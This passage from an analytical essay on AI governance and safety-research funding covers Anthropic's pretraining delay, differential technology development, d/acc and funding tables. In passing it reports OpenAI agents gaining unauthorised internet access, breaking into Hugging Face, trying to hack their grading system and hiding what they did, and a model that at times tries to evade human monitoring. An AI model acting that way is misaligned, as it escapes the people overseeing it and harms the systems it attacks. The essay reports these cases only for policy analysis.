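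| Arrangement | What it binds anyone to do | How others could check |
|---|---|---|
| US-China hotline | Nothing about how either country builds AI | They could learn of an incident that nobody reported |
| Paris Call | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines or common risk limits | Testers could say what a company let them see |
| Guterres's call | Nothing yet | Independent oversight, if countries create it |
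| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Employee-like access for outsiders, by the company's own choice | The evaluators could report broken commitments |

None of these would have stopped anyone determined to cheat. The hotline may still be useful in a crisis, because a government whose networks are under attack from a runaway AI needs to know quickly that the other side didn't send it. The hotline depends on both governments wanting to avoid an accidental war, which even hostile governments usually do.

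Embedded evaluators are the most practical of the four for checking safety work. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. They can watch a company train its models as well as test the finished product. However, neither China nor the United States seems likely to let the other's inspectors work inside its best laboratory. Rivals could more easily count each other's chips and monitor the electricity use of large data centres. Those checks could reveal a secret training run, but they would provide little evidence of how carefully a developer was conducting a known one.

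### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model, the long and expensive first stage of training, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him explaining that the company had decided the next generation needed better alignment, and better security around its weights, than were in place at the time. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

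Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on new capabilities to safety-related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security measures and gained internet access without permission.

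Amodei gave his broader reasons in his September essay. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. He was also alarmed by the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about these dangers, but he argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

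Six weeks is much shorter than a year, and the real delay may be shorter still. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, added the postponement to its model of AI progress. Lifland, who wrote up the results, reports that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The delay is this short mainly because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods with the models they already have, then make up most of the lost time when training begins.

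If that estimate is right, the delay of two or three days also used up less than 2% of Anthropic's six-month lead. That should reassure people who say a responsible company can't slow down because reckless ones will overtake it, but not people who hoped one company's restraint would give the world more time.

Waiting before using a new model for research slows the loop in which AI builds better AI. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

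| Measure | Estimate | Modeled delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks late | Lifland | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait after every model | Lifland | About 2 weeks for fully automated AI research, 4 weeks for AI that can do nearly all office work |
| 14-day wait after every model | Gould and Bostock | 37 days for superintelligence |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | About 2 months for fully automated AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for nearly all office work |
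| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 126 days for superintelligence |

Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, so the two sets of estimates aren't independent. They explain that researchers who have to wait for the newest AI model use the previous one, which is only slightly worse. Even the 60-day rule would therefore fall well short of Amodei's year or two.

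But the six weeks were also for security and alignment work, which a count of days doesn't measure. If Anthropic uses them to protect its weights better, the next model will be harder for a spy agency to steal, whether or not the agency cares about AI safety. A hundred people working for six weeks would also do about 12 person-years of this work, and other companies can use whatever they publish.

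Outsiders can't easily check any of this. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another thought a fake delay would be too risky because an employee would expose it. The embedded evaluators could in principle settle the question.

In his November essay, Amodei argues that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not develop it first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. Another commenter uses rough numbers to defend staying in the race. If things would go well 80% of the time with a careful company in the lead, and 60% of the time with anyone else, the careful company would make the world more dangerous by dropping out. But every company can believe it is the careful one, and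 if they all reason this way, none of them stops.

Amodei would address the worry about China partly by denying it chips. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that he backs three bills on chip controls, and argues that America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks a lead measured in months is too short. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, longer than any American lead could last, so China would have to slow down too. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate a deal. If China refused, American companies would resume research, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

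## What the argument implies for which research to fund

A charity or a research council can fund research to speed up technologies that protect people from developers who will never slow down. Unlike a government, it can't threaten a hostile developer or cut off its chips.

### Getting the protection built first

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential risks*, named this strategy "differential technological development", which means trying to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous. He started from a premise that people who think safety research is futile would accept. If a technology is feasible and very profitable, the world probably can't stop everyone from developing it, because there are many independent powers and no ban can be enforced perfectly. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the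 ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal if the banned technology is a tiny machine that copies itself in the wild. People can still influence how fast each technology develops, though, and sometimes which comes first.

In biology, that meant doing more research into vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delaying biological weapons as long as possible. Bostrom called a technology "neutral" for security if it helps attackers and defenders equally, unless responsible countries get it first.

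Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into advice for governments, charities and companies. They would favour safety, defensive and substitute technologies over ones that increase risk. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), makes the same case under a new name. One of the co-authors, Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, explains the categories:

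- A safety technology changes the dangerous thing itself. From the 1960s, for example, the United States fitted nuclear weapons with electronic locks.
- A defensive technology leaves the dangerous thing alone and reduces the harm it does, as seat belts do in cars.
- A substitute does the same job with less danger, as solar power can for coal.

Alignment and trained refusals are safety technologies, because a developer has to build them into the model. Software patches and vaccines are defensive technologies. A hostile developer can leave out a safety technology or refuse to use a safer substitute, but can't stop other people from installing patches. Even friendly users can make a safety technology useless. For example, Sandberg mentions that the American military resented the locks on its nuclear weapons and may have deliberately set the codes to zeros.

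Sandberg also reviews attempts to ban technologies. Bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one authority can decide. Frontier AI training meets only the first of these conditions, and running a downloaded model meets none. Speeding up a protective technology is often easier than banning a dangerous one, because early money goes further in a neglected field and researchers object less to new funding than to a ban.

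A project also needs only one willing funder, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If ten funders each have an independent 20% chance of recognising a good project, there is an 89% chance that at least one will pay for it.

The strategy depends on predicting what a technology will do, and experts can get this badly wrong. In the 1960s, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep his work secret, and American engineers later used it to design a stealth bomber. Prediction is easier when the danger follows from a technology's basic purpose. Cryptographers know that a powerful quantum computer would break most current encryption, so they are developing replacements before anyone has built such a computer.

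### Buterin's defensive acceleration

In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025), who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, shares Bostrom's preference for protective technology but adds the condition that it should not give more power to central authorities. He calls this approach "d/acc", for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration.

Bostrom and Buterin differ a good deal over who should do the protecting. In 2002 Bostrom thought a technological lead for responsible countries was an advantage, recommended surveillance technology because it makes rules easier to enforce, and accepted preemptive force as a last resort. Buterin wants tools that work whether or not "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". He points out that governments have funded risky virus research and usually exempt their own armed forces from safety rules.

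He illustrates this with an imaginary outbreak in 2042. A software update lets pocket air testers recognise the new virus, and laboratories everywhere receive open instructions for making a vaccine. Most people do nothing special, because filtered air already slows the disease. About 60% wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. The outbreak is over in two months, without anyone having to identify the culprit or order a lockdown.

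Buterin says the most compelling criticism came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that building all this could take decades, while dangerous AI might be only a few years away, so somebody also has to slow the development of dangerous AI. He responds by supporting legal liability for harm. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's AI computing by 90 to 99% for a year or two. New industrial chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved them every week. The bodies could only approve all the chips or none, so they couldn't favour a friendly country.

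Like export controls, this requires cooperation from chipmakers but not from the hostile developer. It would not affect chips already sold. It would also create a very powerful central switch, which is hard to reconcile with a philosophy of decentralisation.

AI companies have adopted some of the vocabulary. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* used the phrase "defensive acceleration" for a programme that gives selected biodefense developers and US government partners access to its GPT-Rosalind model. This defensive programme is hardly decentralised, because OpenAI decides who qualifies.

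### Which research helps if the attacker ignores it?

| Research | Does it help if the hostile actor ignores it? | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Not with the attacker's own AI, but it makes the defenders' AI more trustworthy | Other developers |
| Interpretability (working out how a model reaches its answers) | Same as alignment | Other developers, and defenders who use AI |
| Safeguards on commercial services | Yes, unless the attacker gets around them or has another model | The company running the service |
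| Protection of model weights | Yes, against theft | The developer |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Indirectly, by warning defenders | Testers, and the developer if the model is closed |
| Software hardening | Yes | Software makers and users |
| Biological defense | Yes | Governments, hospitals and DNA suppliers |
| Verification of agreements | Partly, by exposing states that cheat | Governments |

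Alignment research is the hardest to classify. Terrorists won't adopt it for the public's benefit, but defenders are giving AI more and more of their work and need to be able to trust it. An AI that repairs a hospital's software, for example, is also in a position to add flaws. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI promised $1 billion for cyberdefense and introduced its Astra model. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, Astra can at times try to evade human monitoring.

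How much defenders can trust their AI also affects how fast they can work. Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 patches and a person needs two hours to check each one. Checking them all would take one person about a year of full-time work. If the AI were reliable enough for people to check only one patch in ten, it would take five weeks. Since human review is one of the main things slowing defenders down, better alignment could help them against attackers who ignore alignment.

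Interpretability has a similar use because it may reveal whether a model is deceiving people. A defender could also use it to inspect a downloaded model before relying on it.

Defenders can use capability tests to learn that the adaptation buffer has begun, though the tests don't stop malicious developers by themselves. Anyone can run them on an open-weight model without asking its developer, but outsiders can't test a model that a state keeps secret.

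Protecting weights gains less time than it used to, because open-weight models now match the best released models at hacking within months. It matters more for unreleased models, which are further ahead, and against a state that could do a lot of damage in those months.

Verification helps mainly with governments that have signed a treaty. Inspections might have made the Soviet biological program harder to hide, but they would not have affected Aum Shinrikyo. Some checks don't need consent. For example, satellites can photograph a large data centre whether or not its owner has signed a treaty.

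### Teaching AI agents to hack

Some defensive tools would be just as useful to an attacker. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) accepts this and recommends that defenders build hacking agents anyway.

Zhuo and colleagues argue mostly from economics. An attacker can profit from an AI that usually fails, provided each attempt is cheap enough. AISI put the cost of a long simulated attack with DeepSeek V4-Pro at $1.19. At that price, someone who makes $5,000 from each successful break-in profits as long as more than one attempt in about 4,200 succeeds, so even small organisations become worth attacking. Zhuo and colleagues add that removing hacking material from the training data doesn't help much, because a model that reasons well about code can work out new attacks. They conclude that defenders need to discover which attacks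 will work before criminals do.

One proposal is to keep the strongest hacking agents inside isolated copies of real networks and record everything the agents do. Developers would test each new version and use the results to decide where it could run. They would also use what the agents learned to help train separate agents that only detect and repair flaws, and would release only those repair agents to the public.

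Containment is the weakest part of the plan. Five months after the paper appeared, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face during a test and, according to The Straits Times, tried to hide what it had done. Releasing only the repair agents doesn't completely solve the problem either, since a patch can show attackers where the flaw was. Zhuo and colleagues say that ensuring people use these abilities responsibly is a significant challenge.

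Refusing to build agents that discover zero-days now achieves less than it might have earlier. In February 2026, Zhuo and colleagues described training such agents as underexplored. By that autumn, frontier models were finding unknown flaws in large numbers, and an open-weight model could turn public fixes into working attacks.

A funder can still ask whether a project helps defenders more than attackers, or at least sooner. A better tool for finding software flaws is roughly neutral in Bostrom's sense if everyone gets it on the same day. If the people who maintain the software get it months earlier, as some did through Glasswing, it favours defence. Tools for testing and installing patches favour defence even more, because attackers have little use for them.

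### When a shield makes an attack more likely

Calling a technology "defensive" can be misleading, because its effect depends on who has it and whom they are facing. A missile shield protects cities, but it also gives the country that has it less to fear from retaliation, so a rival may feel pressure to strike before the shield is finished. Similarly, a state that secretly vaccinates its own people has less reason to hold back a contagious weapon.

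This is a serious objection to funding every project labeled "defense," but it applies mainly to rival states and to protection that one side keeps for itself. The risk of infecting a foreign population would not deter a lone attacker, and cleaner air in schools gives nobody a reason to attack first. Sharing vaccines and air-filter designs widely also makes it harder for one state to gain an advantage from them. Between states, defensive technology works better alongside diplomacy than as a replacement for it.

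### Safety research that backfires

Alignment research can also increase the dangers it is meant to reduce. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes four ways this could happen. The research may speed up capabilities more than safety, since a model that follows instructions better is also a better product. It may make people overconfident. It may help a malicious owner, which is the trade-off between misalignment and misuse discussed earlier. The fourth and less obvious danger is what the paper calls the "dangerous valley".

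A developer may release a partly safe model that it would have held back if the model had been more dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release would earn the developer $1 billion and bring society $10 billion in benefits. A catastrophe would cost the developer $10 billion, because it can't lose more than it owns, but would cost society $1 trillion. The developer gains from a release if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, while society gains only if it is below 1%. If alignment research cuts the chance from 20% to 5%, the developer releases the model instead of holding it back, and society gets $10 billion in benefits but an expected loss of $50 billion.

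More alignment research would eventually get the model out of the valley, but a regulator could also block the release until the risk was below 1%. Guest and colleagues recommend this kind of licensing, along with outside audits, strong protection for model weights, and sharing some risky findings only with trusted researchers. They are confident that measures like these can make alignment research very beneficial overall.

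They also suggest that public funders should choose the work that reduces large risks the most for each gain in usefulness, because companies already have good reasons to make AI more useful. A charity that pays for a $10 million project adds only $1 million worth of research if companies would have done 90% of it anyway, but $8 million worth if they would have done 20%.

### What funders have promised, and who gets protected

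Governments and AI companies announced several large programmes in 2026. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) describes a British package of more than £600 million for AI security, including £120 million for AISI. The new biosecurity laboratory will first look for ways to detect biological threats early and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The announcement gave no start date and no period over which the government would spend the £100 million.

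| Funder | Amount | Purpose | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| British government | Over £600 million | AI security, including the biosecurity laboratory and AISI | Public money |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Up to £200 million | The same laboratory | Model credits, computing, access and technical help |
| Nvidia | $250 million | British AI safety research | Computing power |
| OpenAI | $1 billion | Computer security for essential services | Subsidised tools, training and support |
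| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion over a year | Life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and other programmes | Charitable funding |
| Hewlett Foundation | $3.4 million | Checking whether AI test scores reflect real laboratory ability | Research grant |

Fortune (2026) reports that the $1 billion pledge from the OpenAI Foundation, the company's charitable arm, followed a commitment of $25 billion to similar causes the previous October. The Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* lists AI resilience as only one of the programmes that will share the $1 billion. OpenAI says that this programme covers children's safety, protection from biological threats, and research on making models safer, so it combines defensive work with research close to alignment.

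UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* describes a far smaller grant, but one that funds work on one of the main uncertainties about biological attack. Governments and companies often judge whether a model is dangerous by its test scores, and the trials with novices suggest that these scores may be a poor guide to what people can do in a laboratory.

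These sums are small beside spending on AI itself. If we count every promise in full, including all of the foundation's $1 billion, they total about $3.3 billion at $1.35 to the pound. Bengio and colleagues put announced investment in data centres at hundreds of billions of dollars. Even if that meant only $200 billion, the promises would be less than 2% of it. The comparison is rough, because data centres also serve defenders and ordinary customers, and organisations were already spending heavily on security and public health.

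There is no comparable total for alignment. It would be hard to calculate because the same work often makes a model both safer and more useful, and a company could reasonably count it toward either goal.

Much of the promised help also consists of the companies' own products. Credits are valuable to a laboratory that needs a frontier model, but they don't pay for nurses, masks or someone to install patches. This matters most for organisations that can't afford their own defenses. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI's $1 billion programme is for water utilities, electricity grids, state and local governments, community banks and non-profits. These are sensible choices, but the United States has roughly 90,000 local governments. If they alone shared the $1 billion equally, each would get about $11,000 worth of help, perhaps a month of a security specialist's time.

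A funder who wants to protect the weakest targets could pay for things that reach them automatically, such as safer default settings and repairs to widely used open-source software. A single repair can then protect a village school even if nobody there understands it. Buterin suggests making the owners of computers liable if an AI takes over their machines and uses them to cause a catastrophe. This would give large companies a strong reason to secure their networks, but it could ruin a small organisation that never had the money to do so. Liability would be fairer if it came with subsidies or applied only to organisations above a certain size.

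### How the best mix depends on who causes the risk

People who disagree about safety research often disagree about where the danger comes from. Bengio and colleagues divide AI's risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, but a funder can't tell from these categories how much of the risk comes from hostile, careless or well-meaning developers.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a funder can spend $100 million on defensive research, on making safety cheaper and required by law, or on the hardest alignment problems. Each would remove these shares of the risk from each kind of developer:

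| Work | Hostile | Careless | Well-meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive research | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Cheaper, required safety | 0% | 25% | 10% |
| Hard alignment problems | 0% | 10% | 30% |

Defensive research scores above zero in every column because a runaway AI would also have to find flaws to exploit. The zeros overstate the case for futility because they leave out the value of trustworthy AI to defenders.

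We can find how much of the total risk each option removes by multiplying these figures by each group's share of the risk and adding the results. Suppose hostile developers cause 70% of the risk, careless ones 20% and well-meaning ones 10%. Defensive research then removes 0.7 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% + 0.1 × 10% = 17% of the total risk.

| Shares of risk (hostile, careless, well-meaning) | Defensive research | Cheaper, required safety | Hard alignment problems |
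|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 17% | 6% | 5% |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 12% | 17% | 12% |
| 10%, 20%, 70% | 11% | 12% | 23% |

The best kind of research to fund is different under each of the three views of the danger. But if returns diminish, a funder with more money shouldn't spend it all on one kind. Suppose the funder has $400 million, and each further $100 million spent on the same kind of research achieves half as much as the one before. Under each view, the best plan is to spend $200 million on the best kind and $100 million on each of the other two. So people with very different fears should agree on three-quarters of the budget, because they would all give each kind at least $100 million. Only someone who thinks hostile developers cause nearly all the risk should spend everything on defense.

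The best use of money also depends on what others already fund. Suppose a charity holds the last view, in which well-meaning developers cause most of the danger, and companies have already spent $200 million on the hard alignment problems. Another $100 million spent there would remove only about 6% of the risk. If nobody has funded the other two kinds of work, the same money would remove 12% if spent on making safety cheaper and required, or 11% if spent on defensive research. The charity should then fund both before any more alignment work, even though it worries mainly about accidents.

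The shares also overlap. When a criminal attacks a hospital with a model that a careless company published without safeguards, the harm depends on both. Persuading the company to give defenders a few months' warning would also reduce the risk from the criminal, so the zero assigned to making safety cheaper and mandatory is probably too low.
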